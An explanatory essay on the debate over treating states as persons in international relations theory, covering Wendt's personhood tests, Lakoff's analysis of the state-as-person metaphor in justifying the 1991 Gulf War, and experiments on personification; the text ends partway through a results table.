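# Objections to Treating States as Persons, and Whether They Apply to AI Systems

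## What does it mean to call a state a person?

Journalists, politicians and scholars of international relations (IR) describe states in much the same words they use for human beings. They say that states want territory, fear their neighbours, make and break promises, and sometimes deserve punishment. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, finds this habit in nearly every school of IR, including Marxism and feminism, and calls it one of the few things almost everyone in the field agrees on. The idea that a corporate body has a personality of its own comes from medieval Europe, but Westerners did not routinely apply it to states until the eighteenth century, and in some places people still don't.

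Critics object that a state is an abstraction, and that talking about what it wants hides the people inside it and makes wars easier to justify. Their opponents reply that states do act on intentions of their own. There is now a similar argument about AI systems, which people also describe as single agents with aims.

### What ordinary sentences attribute to a state

When we say "Iraq invaded Kuwait," we attribute an action to Iraq. Iraqi soldiers drove tanks across the border in August 1990 on Saddam Hussein's orders, and nobody disputes that the sentence is true. "France is angry" is harder to interpret. Anger is ordinarily something a creature feels, so a listener may reasonably ask whether it is felt by the president, the foreign ministry, most French people, or a separate entity called France.

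Sentences about needs and demands fall somewhere in between. In *Principle of economy of language and the question of anthropomorphism of state*, Filary-Szczepanik (2020) finds such language in all five of the classic works of IR theory he examines. He quotes Hans Morgenthau on the quarrel over armaments between the world wars. France insists that it needs a larger army because Germany has more people. Germany demands artillery and aircraft because of its position among potentially hostile nations. Diplomats must have said these things, but Morgenthau attributes the needs to the countries. Raymond Aron, whose work is also among the five, asks how the victors should punish a "criminal" state, and considers taking away its territory and forbidding it to arm. Filary-Szczepanik remarks that Aron could have written about punishing officials instead.

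Saying that a state acted may imply less about the state than it seems to. Fleming (2017), in *Artificial persons and attributed actions*, separates the question of how to interpret a sentence such as "North Korea conducted a nuclear test" from the question of what a state is. He addresses the first using Thomas Hobbes's theory of attributed action, on which one party's deed can count as another's, much as a lawyer's signature can bind a client. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes allowed that even a bridge, which has no mind, could act through its overseer. So "North Korea conducted a nuclear test" could be true whether or not North Korea has a mind. It is much less clear that this works for anger, because an ambassador who can sign a treaty for France may not be able to be angry for it.

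### The vocabulary of the debate

A metaphor lets people understand one thing through what they know of another. In the state-as-person metaphor, the state has a home, neighbours, health, friends and enemies. The linguist George Lakoff argued in 1991 that this metaphor helped to justify the Gulf War. Metonymy names one thing by another connected with it. "We must get Saddam out of Kuwait" uses the ruler's name for the Iraqi army, and "Washington denied the report" uses a city's name for a government. Metonymy requires no likeness, and Saddam's name can stand for the Iraqi army because he ruled Iraq. Metaphor and metonymy often occur together, because a ruler's name gives people a particular human being to picture when they imagine the state as a person.

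Personification is speaking of something that is not an individual human as if it were one, as in "Poland feels betrayed". The word describes a way of speaking, whether or not what is said is true. Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental qualities to something that is not human. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, but Filary-Szczepanik follows a dictionary of literary terms in which anthropomorphism gives a thing human traits without changing what it is, while personification turns it into a human figure. By that standard, Marianne, the woman in the red cap who stands for France on stamps and coins, is a personification. Morgenthau's France is only anthropomorphised, because it has needs and makes demands as a person does but still has the natural resources and industrial capacity of a state.

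Reification is treating an abstraction, or a pattern of human activity, as a thing that exists and acts by itself. One source of the idea is the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who in *Science and the Modern World* (1925) called mistaking the abstract for the concrete the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness". He thought physicists had mistaken a useful abstraction, bits of matter each at a definite place and time, for nature itself. The same charge can also be made about politics. For example, ministers argue, a parliament votes, clerks change the figures in a table, and a newspaper reports that the state has decided to cut pensions. According to critics, a reader who then looks for something besides these officials that made the decision is making Whitehead's mistake.

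Reification and personification can each occur without the other. A writer who describes the state as a machine that keeps running no matter who works in it reifies the state without personifying it. The sentence "France fears a German revival" personifies France, but a writer can use it without reifying anything if they remember that "France" is short for a great many people.

The last term, unitary actor, comes from theories of choice. It means a collective treated as having one set of beliefs and preferences and making one choice. Wendt lists what the usual model of a rational actor requires: a single identity that persists over time, beliefs about the surroundings, desires that are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), and the ability to choose rationally, which usually means picking the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose, for illustration,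 that an analyst applies this model to Iraq in July 1990. She scores unopposed possession of Kuwait at 10, staying at home at 0 and a lost war at −20, and writes *p* for the probability that the United States will fight and win. Invading has an expected utility of 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*, so the model predicts an invasion if *p* is below one third. The calculation leaves out the individual people in Baghdad, such as a general who thinks that *p* is one half or a minister who would rather lose the war than his job.

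### Wendt's kinds of person and his three tests

Wendt wrote his article for a 2004 forum on the state as person in the *Review of International Studies*. Patrick Jackson organised the forum, and he, Iver Neumann and Colin Wight each disputed Wendt's claim, in a 1999 book, that "states are people too". IR scholars had shown little interest in the question until then. For decades, the only sustained modern treatment Wendt knew of was a 1959 essay by Arnold Wolfers.

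Wendt attributes much of the trouble to the word "person", which has several meanings. A psychological person has mental attributes such as beliefs and aims. A legal person has rights and obligations in a community of law, and a moral person is accountable under a moral code. A baby has legal rights long before anyone can reason with it or blame it. Women have always been psychological persons, though for much of history the law did not count them as legal ones. Wendt thinks corporations can be moral persons without being psychological ones. States are clearly legal persons, since they sign treaties and sue one another in court, and most of the dispute is about whether they are psychological persons.

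Wendt also asks whether personhood comes from the inside, through the structures and processes within a body, or from the outside, through a society's recognition. Courts in medieval Europe put animals on trial, with juries and punishments. The animals were persons to the humans in the courtroom, although they understood nothing of the trial. Far more often, societies have refused to recognise women and racial minorities as persons, although they had every capacity that personhood requires. Recognition and internal structure can also diverge for states. Taiwan governs its territory but lacks general recognition as a sovereign state, while Somalia, which had no effective government when Wendt wrote, kept its recognition. Wendt concentrates on psychological persons and on the inside because he regards that as the hard case. Hardly anyone doubts that people can make a state a person for themselves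 by treating it as one.

Wendt then sets three internal tests for being a person in the full sense: having intentions, in the sense of acting on purposes; being an organism; and being conscious, in the sense of having a capacity for subjective experience. IR scholars usually grant states only the first, and in Wendt's experience most of them back away even from that when pressed on whether state persons are real. Having intentions is a weak test anyway, since the rational-actor model, as Wendt notes, also fits animals and machines.

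Wendt holds that states pass the first test because a group's intentions need not reduce to those of its members. His verdict on the second is mixed. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, so he uses five features that organisms tend to have: individuality, organisation, homeostasis (maintaining themselves against decay), some autonomy from their surroundings, and genetic reproduction. States do fairly well on the first four. They maintain a boundary, they can last for centuries, and most of the information that crosses their borders has no effect on what they do. But states do not reproduce genetically, and their parts can outlive them. In Wendt's example, a leg cut off a laboratory rat dies. The Czechs and Slovaks, however, survived the end of Czechoslovakia. He settles on "superorganism", a word biologists use for colonies of bees and ants.

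The example of an angry France also raises the question of whether states can be conscious. Wendt considers Todd Hall's proposal that a state becomes angry when someone's words violate the identity contained in the story its members share about it. But while each member may feel angry on the state's behalf, that does not give the state an experience of its own. Wendt concludes that if reality is ultimately physical, as physicalism holds, states cannot be conscious. He adds that physicalism has not explained consciousness in individuals either.

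Lerner (2021), in *What's it like to be a state?*, is more open to the idea. He argues that states integrate information in complex ways and respond to events in ways that do not reduce to the responses of individuals. IR scholars could therefore, he concludes, work with a pragmatic notion of state consciousness, whether or not anyone can show that states are conscious. In *Awkward States* (2022), on the IR blog Duck of Minerva, Simon Frankel Pratt replied that Lerner stretches words such as "introspection" when he applies them to the functions of a state, and that doing so seems to assume that states can have minds. The objection looks sound. Officials learn a lot about their own country from a census, for example, but only someone who already believed that the country had a mind would call this introspection.

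Another post, Duck of Minerva's *A state of mind is a contagious thing*, objects more radically that any test of this sort has to treat outward behaviour as a sign of an inner process, when the test is supposed to establish that the process exists. The post therefore treats personhood as a moral question about whom we count as "beings like us". If this objection is right, it counts against Wendt's first test as much as his third, because observers infer intentions from behaviour too.

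### Real persons, as-if persons, products of practice

Realism about state persons is the view that states really have intentions, and that these are not reducible to the intentions of their members. It is unrelated to political realism, the school of international relations that explains world politics by the struggle for power and security. Robert Gilpin, for example, was a prominent political realist, but he wrote that "the state does not really exist".

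Wendt is the best-known realist about state persons, but he came to that view gradually. In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt (1992) claimed only that one could draw a "theoretically productive analogy" between individuals and states. He gave two reasons in a footnote. First, mainstream IR already talked this way, and he wanted to criticise it from within. Second, states, as collections of individuals, treat one another as persons with interests and fears, which helps to make them such persons. He called his anthropomorphism "merely suggestive", and said that a full theory would need the social psychology of groups.

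On the as-if view, states are not persons, but theories may treat them as persons because doing so is useful. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) compares states to firms in a market, and on Filary-Szczepanik's reading, Waltz's state is a useful fiction that lets the theory explain things. Yet readers of Waltz need only a few pages to find states that seek worthy ends and cannot figure out how to reach them. Filary-Szczepanik's explanation is that words for human beings are the shortest way to say what a government did, and he recalls that the audience at one of his workshops paid more attention once he described states as wanting and thinking things. One workshop is thin evidence, though the explanation is plausible. But it does not explain why talking this way should help people make sense of events, and Wendt found that success hard to reconcile with a mere fiction.

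Although Lerner is interested in conscious states, he says in Duck of Minerva's *Conscious States in a World of Make Believe* (2022) that he prefers the as-if view. According to Wendt, this view and realism differ over whether scholars could do without state persons. If the as-if view is correct, scholars could in principle replace every sentence about a state with sentences about people and lose only brevity, but if realism is correct, they would also lose some knowledge of world politics.

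Another position is that practices produce state persons. David Campbell describes foreign policy as a performance that draws the boundary between a domestic inside and a foreign outside, so the state is the result of such performances rather than their author. Jackson's contribution to the forum, which reverses Wendt's slogan to "People are States Too", examines the social practices that make something a person, and Neumann (2004), in *Beware of organicism*, disagrees with Wendt about the idea of a state's self. As-if theorists trace the state back to individuals and stop there, whereas Jackson thinks that social practices produce individual persons as well. Laffey, in *Locating identity*, argues that Campbell's account is a weak explanation because it gives representation too large a part in social life.

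### False, misleading or harmful

Critics of personification often mix several complaints together. In *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics*, a reply to Wendt, Lomas (2005) doubts that any state is in practice the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect if it existed. The second complaint is a moral judgement, so it could stand even if the first, which is about what states are like, were mistaken.

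To assess the charge that personification is false, we need a philosophical account of what it takes to have intentions or feelings, and then facts about how states reach decisions, such as who took part and whether the outcome matched what any of them wanted. As-if theorists can accept the charge, because they never claimed that talk of states as persons was true.

Whether personification misleads is a separate question, because true sentences can mislead and false assumptions can be harmless. "Iraq invaded Kuwait" is true, but it may leave a listener with the impression that Iraqis in general wanted the war. An astronomer who treats a planet as a single point assumes something false but still gets the orbit nearly right. In IR, the worry is often about concepts that scholars borrow from individual psychology, a step that *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International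 Relations and Chinese Nationalism* treats with scepticism. Pratt objects to anthropomorphism on practical grounds. He finds it unhelpful and thinks that talk of minds gives better answers when it is about human beings. Supporting such an objection would require comparing the explanations and predictions people reach when they do and don't treat the state as a person, or testing what different wordings lead readers to believe.

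The charge that calling states persons does harm needs evidence about consequences. Wendt takes the charge seriously, and his own view gives him reason to. If state persons are real, someone can make claims on their behalf against individuals, and he names fascism, genocide and war among the possible consequences. Proving that states are persons would therefore not answer the charge, and might make it more serious. The history of the idea does not settle the matter either. Fascists adopted the picture of the state as an organism, but Wendt cites Pheng Cheah's finding that it began as part of the liberal Enlightenment. A critic who blames a particular war on personification has to show that fewer people would have supported the war if its advocates had spoken of ministers, conscripts and civilians instead of the state.

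## How did Lakoff say the person metaphor helped justify the Gulf War?

By the end of December 1990, Iraqi troops had occupied Kuwait for almost five months, and the United Nations Security Council had authorised force if they stayed beyond 15 January. Lakoff (1990), in *George Lakoff on "Metaphor and War"*, tried to explain how President George H. W. Bush had, as Lakoff saw it, convinced most Americans that a war would be moral. At 7,000 words, the paper was far too long for an opinion page, and no journal could print it in two weeks, so he used computer networks. Dave Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, posted it for him on 31 December to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. On 6 January, 11 days before the bombing began, Lakoff (1991), in *Use of Metaphor in Justifications for War*, offered it to a mailing list for humanities scholars, with a letter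 asking readers to pass it on. He hoped that a large public debate on the networks would attract the press and reopen the question of whether to fight.

### How a metaphor carries an inference

Lakoff had developed the theory behind the essay with the philosopher Mark Johnson in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). Their account, usually called conceptual metaphor theory, holds that metaphor is primarily a way of thinking and only secondarily a way of talking. People understand a less familiar subject, the target domain, by matching its parts to those of a familiar one, the source domain. English speakers talk about spending, saving and wasting time, for example, because they understand time through money. People also draw conclusions from this matching, or mapping. If time is money, a friend who arrives an hour late has cost you something and may owe you for it. Other things we know about money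 don't carry over, since nobody can deposit an hour in a bank and withdraw it years later.

Lakoff says a metaphor highlights some features of its target and hides others, meaning that people who think with it notice the highlighted features and tend to overlook the rest.

Before the idea that a just war is a rescue could justify fighting Iraq, someone had to say who the victim was, who the villain was and what crime he had committed. Lakoff calls these answers metaphorical definitions. Most people share the general system of metaphors without noticing it, but a president can choose the definitions, and much of the essay is about whether Bush's definitions fitted the facts.

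### From a healthy person to a just war

In Lakoff's system, the state also has a character, which may be peaceful or aggressive, industrious or lazy, and it is healthy when its economy is. James Baker, the secretary of state, said that Saddam Hussein was "sitting on our economic lifeline", and Bush spoke of a "stranglehold" on the economy. The literal danger was that Saddam might control enough oil to raise the price or cut the supply, in which case Americans would pay more for fuel and some would lose their jobs. If the economy is the state's health, that danger becomes a death threat. This helped justify the war, because most people think it permissible to kill a strangler in self-defence, but hardly anyone thinks the same of killing to keep petrol cheap.

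In Lakoff's account of the metaphor, a state's strength is its military power and its maturity is its industrialisation. Poorer countries are therefore seen as children, whom the adults may teach or discipline. Lakoff finds this idea in Bush's objection to letting Iraq keep part of the Rumaila oilfield and two islands that would give it a port on the Gulf. Bush said that this would be "rewarding aggression", as if Iraq were a neighbourhood bully. This is one of Lakoff's weaker examples, because someone can worry that letting a government gain territory by invading gives other governments a reason to do the same, without thinking of the invader as a child.

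In this system, wrongdoing creates a debt, and the wrongdoer must return what he took, pay compensation or suffer punishment to balance the moral books. The person metaphor makes war a fight between two people, as when officials talk of pushing Iraq back or delivering a knockout punch. A just war is then a fight that settles a moral debt, and Westerners know this kind of story from fairy tales. A villain commits a crime against an innocent victim. A hero, who may also be the victim, makes sacrifices and perhaps a hard journey across the sea, then defeats the villain and wins the community's gratitude. The villain may be cunning, but he is evil by nature and nobody can reason with him, so casting Iraq as the villain rules out negotiation without giving an argument against it.

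Bush at first used two casts for the story:

| | Rescue scenario | Self-defence scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Villain | Iraq | Iraq |
| Hero | United States | United States |
| Victim | Kuwait | United States and other industrialised countries |
| Crime | Kidnap and rape | A threat to economic health, and so a death threat |

According to Lakoff, Americans could not accept the self-defence scenario because it amounted to trading lives for oil. It also clashed with the rescue scenario, because the hero of a rescue has to act selflessly and a government protecting its oil supply is acting for itself. The administration settled on the rescue scenario, and Lakoff thought the public, the media and Congress had accepted it as moral justification for war. He cites no polls to show that Americans rejected the first scenario or accepted the second.

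There is much better evidence that Bush told this story. Lakoff (1991) revised the essay after the fighting, and in *Metaphor and War* he quotes Bush's address to Congress of 6 March 1991: "Saddam Hussein was the villain; Kuwait the victim."

Bush's sentence sets a man against a country by using the ruler-for-state metonymy, which lets one person play the villain. Lakoff observes that speakers use this metonymy only for leaders they regard as rulers. Americans would therefore have found it strange to describe an invasion of Kuwait by saying "George Bush marched into Kuwait", though Iraqis would not. Americans thus spoke of Iraq as one man but did not speak of their own country that way.

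A fairy tale also ends when the hero wins, and Lakoff thought this expectation especially out of place in the Gulf. If Iraqi troops withdrew, Saddam would still be in power with his army intact. If the Americans destroyed the army, Iraq could not defend itself against Syria or Iran. In the revised essay, Lakoff adds that the US government wanted neither a Shiite victory inside Iraq, which would strengthen Iran, nor a Kurdish one, which would threaten Turkey, and so would probably not prevent Saddam from slaughtering both groups. That forecast was more accurate than his 1990 prediction that war would sharply raise the price of oil. The price fell sharply once the bombing began, and he left the prediction out of the revised text.

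### The experts' rational actor

Lakoff argues that foreign policy specialists, though they would not say they were retelling a fairy tale, start from the same metaphor of the state as a person. He says they add some metaphors of their own, which they teach as plain truth.

Lakoff's account begins with everyday talk about actions. People speak of an effect as an object that passes from one party to another, so that sanctions "give" Iraq economic difficulties. They measure the value of a thing by what they would exchange for it, and they call increases in well-being "gains" and decreases "costs". Together, these metaphors make an action look like a purchase, or like a bet if its outcome is uncertain. Bush, for example, compared his strategy to a poker game in which he shouldn't show his cards. Since probability theory, decision theory and game theory apply to betting, social scientists conclude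 that they apply to risky action in general. Economists add that a rational person maximises gains and minimises losses. Experts then put a state in that person's place, which gives them the rational actor of international relations textbooks.

The last piece comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who called war the pursuit of politics by other means. In Lakoff's account, treating politics as a business makes war a business decision, so a country should fight if the gains minus the costs would be greater than if it stayed out. Morality matters only if acting immorally would hurt the country politically. In November 1990 the *New York Times* reported that a national debate had begun on whether to fight, and asked what the country's political object was and how much sacrifice it was worth. As Lakoff reads the coverage, the debaters disagreed about the size of the gains and costs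 but took the rule for granted.

Lakoff's main complaint is that *C*₁ includes American casualties, equipment and money, because they are American assets, but leaves out Iraqi deaths. In Vietnam, American officials even counted dead Viet Cong as a measure of what they were gaining, which put those deaths in *G*₁. In the revised essay, Lakoff adds the oil spill in the Gulf and the burning wells. He says the military knew beforehand that Saddam would cause both, and judged them acceptable costs. He thinks the assessment would have been very different if the oil had threatened Florida or Texas.

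An analyst could use the same inequality and count an Iraqi life and an American life equally. Foreigners are left out because the analyst treats the state as a self-interested person and counts only what happens to it. Lakoff is therefore right to single out the state-as-person metaphor. His separate objection to putting any figure on pain and death would apply to an impartial analyst too. That objection is harder to accept in full, since a government choosing between war and sanctions has to compare the suffering each would cause.

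The public's fairy tale also cast Saddam as an irrational demon, while the experts' story, based on Clausewitz, required a rational opponent. The administration said it would "increase the cost" to Saddam of staying in Kuwait, which makes sense only if he weighed consequences. It also warned of his nuclear programme, although a rational man in his position could be deterred. He was between eight months and five years away from a single crude bomb, while Israel had an estimated 100 to 200 bombs and the United States had thousands of warheads. Lakoff saw no evidence that Saddam was irrational, and he thought American officials misjudged what Saddam wanted. Many Arabs admired Saddam for standing up to the United States at all, and a proverb reportedly popular in Iraq held that one day as a cock is better than a year as a chicken.

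This changes what the rational-actor model predicts. The analyst who scored Kuwait at 10 and a lost war at −20 expected an invasion only if the probability *p* of an American victory was below one third. But if merely surviving a war with the United States would make Saddam a hero, he might score a lost war at only −2. The expected utility of invading is then 10(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 10 − 12*p*, so he invades whenever *p* is below five sixths. The analyst would have been wrong to score a lost war by its harm to Iraq, because Saddam made the decision and cared about something else.

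### "War serves our national interest"

Bush said going to war would "serve our vital national interests". The first four steps of the inference below come from Lakoff's account of what "national interest" means, and the last two apply that account to the Gulf.

1. It is in a person's interest to be healthy and strong.
2. The United States is a person.
3. A state's health is its economy, and its strength is its armed forces.
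4. So it is in the interest of the United States to have a sound economy and powerful armed forces.
5. Iraqi control of Gulf oil threatens the American economy, and war would end that control.
6. So war serves the national interest.

When Bush spoke of "our" interests, a listener would usually also infer that what is good for the United States is good for Americans. But a country's output can rise while many of its citizens get poorer, and those who gain from a war may not be those who fight it. This problem doesn't arise for an actual person, whose organs don't have interests of their own.

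Lakoff says the metaphor hides class, ethnic and religious divisions, party politics, the environment, and the power of the armed forces and big companies. Politicians and policy makers define the national interest, and he thinks they listen more to the rich than to the poor and more to developers than to ecologists. Poor people, and black and Hispanic Americans in particular, served in the armed forces in disproportionate numbers and would suffer more of the casualties. The metaphor also hides the option of using less oil. Many commentators thought changing energy policy would be more rational than going to war, but if economic health includes dependence on imported oil, their proposal sounds like answering an attack on your health by redefining health.

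The armed forces had their own interest in a war, which would protect a budget threatened by the end of the Cold War. In the revised essay, Lakoff points out that an Air Force general, Brent Scowcroft, headed the National Security Council and played a major part in advising Bush to fight. He concludes that the military appears to have been decisive in preserving its own influence. That goes beyond his evidence, because Scowcroft's rank shows only that he may have had a motive, not that he acted on it. Also, two retired chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, William Crowe and David Jones, had urged the Senate in November 1990 to give sanctions more time.

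The metaphor also obscures facts about foreign countries. Kuwait appears in the rescue story as a defenceless maiden, but it was an absolute monarchy where, according to the 1990 essay, 400,000 citizens lived alongside 2.2 million foreign workers who lacked citizens' rights. The revised essay doubles the number of citizens to 800,000, but foreigners are still nearly three quarters of the population. Most of the Iraqis whom American bombs would kill were conscripts, reservists and civilians who had taken no part in the atrocities in Kuwait. Thinking of states as persons also makes their borders look more natural than they are. Arab nationalists and Islamic fundamentalists both spoke of a brotherhood wider than any existing state, and many poor Arabs resented British-drawn borders that had left the oil to a few. People who think of each state as a person with a right to go on living will find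 these views hard to understand.

Lakoff says that Kuwait's faults did not justify what the Iraqi army did there. Those faults weaken the fairy tale, which needs an innocent victim, but they weaken the legal case for the war much less, because the rule against annexing a neighbour also protects monarchies that treat people badly. That rule treats states as legal persons, but people can apply it without thinking of Kuwait as innocent.

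### Did the metaphor cause the support?

Lakoff calls metaphorical thought inescapable and in itself neither good nor bad. In the closing remarks of the revised essay, he objects that foreign policy makers don't notice their metaphors, check systematically what those metaphors hide, or imagine more benign ones. He also says that metaphor doesn't fully explain the war, and mentions the corporate interests opposed to a new energy policy.

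Lakoff says the habit of treating states as persons is hard to avoid, and his own writing supports this. He writes that Iraq saw itself as having fought Iran partly for Kuwait's benefit, and that Kuwait took advantage of Iraq by buying its currency cheaply. This personifies both states and portrays Kuwait as a greedy creditor. Bush had used the same metaphor to portray Kuwait as a victim, so it can evidently serve either side of the argument.

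Lakoff's essay is hard to read as an explanation of why Americans supported the war. He shows with many quotations that officials and journalists used the language of persons, but he doesn't compare people who heard this language with people who heard something else. Americans may have supported the war because Iraq had invaded a small neighbour, and then described it in the usual words. Bush may have chosen those words because he already wanted a war. If nearly everyone talked about states as persons, the habit can't by itself explain why some people wanted to fight and others didn't. Lakoff praises the experts who told Congress about alternatives to war, but he says most of the testimony stayed within Clausewitz's metaphor.

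Lakoff says the public saw through the self-defence scenario, which is also a problem for the causal reading. That scenario used the state-as-person metaphor just as the rescue scenario did, with its talk of a lifeline and a stranglehold. But by his account people objected to trading lives for oil, so they noticed the American soldiers whom the metaphor was supposed to hide. Perhaps they found Iraqi conscripts easier to overlook. Lakoff's essay can't settle this, because doing so would take experiments in which similar people read different wordings.

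Lakoff does establish a narrower but useful point, that some of the arguments for the war need the metaphor as a premise. Without it, one cannot infer a right of self-defence from an expensive oil supply, or a gain for everyone from a gain for the nation. A critic can show this by analysing the arguments, whatever caused people to believe them. Lakoff's analysis still starts from two states that people then describe, well or badly, whereas David Campbell, writing about the same war, asks how descriptions help to produce the states.

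Lakoff offers another metaphor, war as violent crime (murder, assault, kidnapping, arson, rape and theft), to show what Clausewitz's metaphor hides. He noticed that Americans already reported the Iraqi invasion in these terms but never discussed their own planned attack that way. This alternative may still treat states as persons, because a crime needs a criminal and a victim. General Norman Schwarzkopf had called the occupation a "rape" of Kuwait, which makes one state the rapist and another the woman he attacks, as in the rescue scenario. The metaphor avoids personifying states only when the speaker names human beings, such as a soldier who shot a prisoner and the officer who ordered it. The description is then hardly a metaphor, and a court could take up the charge.

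The crime metaphor is also incomplete. Lakoff says that it presents only the moral dimension of war, not the political and economic ones. It also makes an invasion and the defence against it look alike, because both consist of killing people and burning things. The metaphor is therefore not enough to judge whether anyone should have fought for Kuwait.

### Can a scholar use the metaphor knowingly?

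If the fault lies in failing to notice the metaphor, scholars who use it knowingly might be blameless. Höne (2014) defends such a position in *The State-as-Person in International Relations Theory*, though she argues against Wendt and does not discuss Lakoff's Gulf essay in making her case. She thinks Wendt offers a false choice between real state persons and a mere metaphor, because it assumes that a metaphor is an ornament a careful writer could replace with a literal statement.

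Höne borrows a distinction from the philosopher Richard Boyd. A pedagogical metaphor helps to explain a theory that scientists can state without it, as when a teacher compares the atom to a solar system. A theory-constitutive metaphor supplies the theory's concepts and suggests what to investigate next. Psychologists used one when they borrowed the language of computers to describe memory as the storage and retrieval of information. Höne argues that the state-as-person metaphor is theory-constitutive in IR. Nobody can point to a state as they can to a tree, so scholars need some image of it, and she prefers a person to a machine or an organism. Hedley Bull, a leading theorist of international society, had called the use of analogies "a sign of infancy in a subject". Höne replies that choosing metaphors carefully is a sign of maturity. Although she favors the person metaphor, she holds that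 only human beings act, alone or in groups.

Höne's distinction between metaphor and strict analogy applies directly to the Gulf War. Someone who reasons by strict analogy infers from likeness in some respects to likeness in others. For example, they might argue that because states resemble people in having aims, they also resemble them in having a life to defend. A metaphor, as Höne understands it, only gives researchers a reason to look for further likenesses, which they may not find. By this standard, "economic lifeline" could have started an inquiry into how much an oil shortage would hurt and whom, but the speakers Lakoff quotes treated it as a conclusion.

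Höne disagrees with Lakoff and Johnson about where the state-as-person metaphor comes from. In later work, they traced all metaphors to bodily experience, but she says people project their culture's idea of a person onto states. She links the picture of human beings as isolated and gain-seeking to the rise of modern capitalism. If she is right, the experts' rational actor is flawed partly because it rests on a poor theory of persons. A scholar could keep the metaphor but start from people who have emotions and whose sense of themselves depends on how others treat them. Such a scholar might have paid more attention to Arab dignity in 1990. This would be one way to meet Lakoff's request for more benign metaphors.

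The defence works better for scholars, who have professional reasons to look for the places where a comparison breaks down, than for a president who needs votes for a war and has no such reasons. Höne acknowledges that metaphors can be tools of propaganda as well as of thought, and that the line between the two isn't always clear, but she sets the problem aside.

### The same story in 2003

Lakoff (2003) returned to the subject in *Metaphor and War, Again* on 18 March 2003, a day or two before the American invasion of Iraq. He found the same metaphors in use again. Americans said that Saddam was a tyrant who had to be stopped, and their government insisted that it had no quarrel with the Iraqi people. Lakoff replied that the 3,000 bombs planned for the first two days would not fall only on Saddam. In the metaphor, Iraq was now an armed teenage hoodlum who needed to be taught a lesson. France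 and Germany, which opposed the war, were fair-weather friends, since a friend is supposed to help when asked.

The administration used both scenarios again, with some of the roles changed. The self-defence story now depended on a link between Saddam and al-Qaeda. There was no good evidence for this link, but Lakoff says the administration had convinced 40 per cent of the public of it simply by asserting it. The threat was now a terrorist attack on Americans, which may explain why this story worked better than the one about oil. In the rescue story, the victims were Saddam's neighbours and the Iraqi people themselves. This complicates the charge that personifying Iraq hides the Iraqis, because the administration constantly talked about them as people awaiting rescue, though it left out that the rescuers would kill some of them.

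Lakoff had also become more pessimistic about whether facts change people's minds. He now wrote that people hold frames and metaphors physically in the circuits of their brains, and that when the facts don't fit, they keep the frames and ignore the facts. He gives no evidence in the article for so strong a claim, and some of what he writes there seems to conflict with it. He says that millions of people around the world could see that the fairy tale did not fit, and presumably they talked about states as persons too. To explain why so many Americans accepted the story, he has to cite the administration, the press and the lack of an effective Democratic opposition.

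Lakoff conceded that his 1990 paper had not stopped the first war and that this one would not stop the second. He thought it worth writing anyway, because people who can say what is going on may be able to change it, "at least in the long run".

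## Does describing a state as a person change what people think?

Lakoff's essay left open whether the metaphor changed anyone's mind, and political psychologists were slow to run experiments on such effects. Dolan and McGraw reported one in *Personifying the State* (2007), where they wrote that there was "virtually no systematic empirical work" on the question.

### Picturing a leader or a parliament

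Dolan and McGraw start from the idea that most people find a state too abstract to think about directly and picture something more concrete instead. Their experiment varied whether this was the country's most prominent political figure, its parliament or a social group, and measured how people formed an opinion of the state and how strong that opinion was.

Psychologists distinguish two ways of forming an opinion. Suppose you read ten news items about a foreign country. If you judge on-line, you adjust your opinion a little after each item, and you keep the opinion after you have forgotten the items. If your judgement is memory-based, you form an opinion only when asked for one, from what you can still recall. People tend to judge on-line when they think they are dealing with a single, consistent thing, such as another person. Dolan and McGraw therefore expected people to judge a leader on-line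 and form strong attitudes, and to judge a parliament from memory and form weaker ones. The results supported both predictions, but the results for a social group, which they also tested, were inconsistent.

If the finding carries over to the Gulf crisis, an American who pictured Saddam while following the news for five months would have ended up with a firmer opinion of Iraq than one who pictured the Iraqi parliament. Whether that opinion was favorable or hostile would still have depended on the news.

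Dolan and McGraw also use "personification" for something closer to the ruler-for-state metonymy than to the state-as-person metaphor. They put a human being in the state's place, whereas the metaphor gives the state itself a character and health. Their result is therefore better evidence about sentences like "Saddam marched into Kuwait" than about sentences that call Iraq a bully.

*Tell Me Who Is Your Leader* (2018) reports an online experiment in which news about a foreign leader's behaviour and personality changed how much readers liked and respected the country, and what they thought its citizens were typically like. *National Leaders' Personality Cues and Americans' Attitudes Toward Their Countries* (2019) reports four more experiments, with 1,751 participants in all. Coverage of a leader affected whether Americans intended to support economic and military aid to the country, buy its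 products or go there on holiday.

Meital Balmas and Eran Halperin ran another four experiments, with 884 participants, for *I Care About Your Plight, But Only If I Like Your Leader*. People who read a favourable article about a national leader felt more empathy for citizens in distress than people who read an unfavourable one. Young (2021), in *We feel more empathy towards citizens of countries with good, popular leaders*, notes that empathy was also greater when the leader was popular at home. Readers may have taken a leader's popularity as evidence about the people who supported him. That inference is somewhat reasonable in a democracy, but much less so in Iraq in 1990, where nobody could safely oppose Saddam.

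These experiments support part of Lakoff's worry, since they suggest that hatred of a ruler can spread to people who never chose him. But the researchers varied what the leader was like, not how the article described the state. Readers may connect a ruler with his people no matter how a journalist words the story.

### Who was George Bush, if Saddam was Hitler?

During the Gulf crisis, supporters of war compared Saddam to Hitler, while opponents warned of another Vietnam. On 17 and 18 January 1991, as the bombing began, Spellman and Holyoak (*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, 1992) asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to name the closest Second World War match for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Bush.

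The United States of 1991 can plausibly be matched with Britain, which led the early opposition to Hitler, or with the United States of the 1940s. Bush can therefore be matched with either Churchill or Roosevelt. Spellman and Holyoak predicted that students would match Bush with the leader of whichever country they matched with the United States of 1991.

Spellman and Holyoak analysed the answers of 42 of the 122 students who tried the task. These students matched Iraq to Germany, gave some match for Kuwait, and chose one of the expected matches for both Bush and his country. In a second experiment, in February and March, 76 other students read one of four short histories of the war before they did the matching. All four histories were accurate, but each emphasised a different combination of leader and country. Spellman and Holyoak could classify the answers of 50 of these students.

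| Match for Bush and for the United States | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
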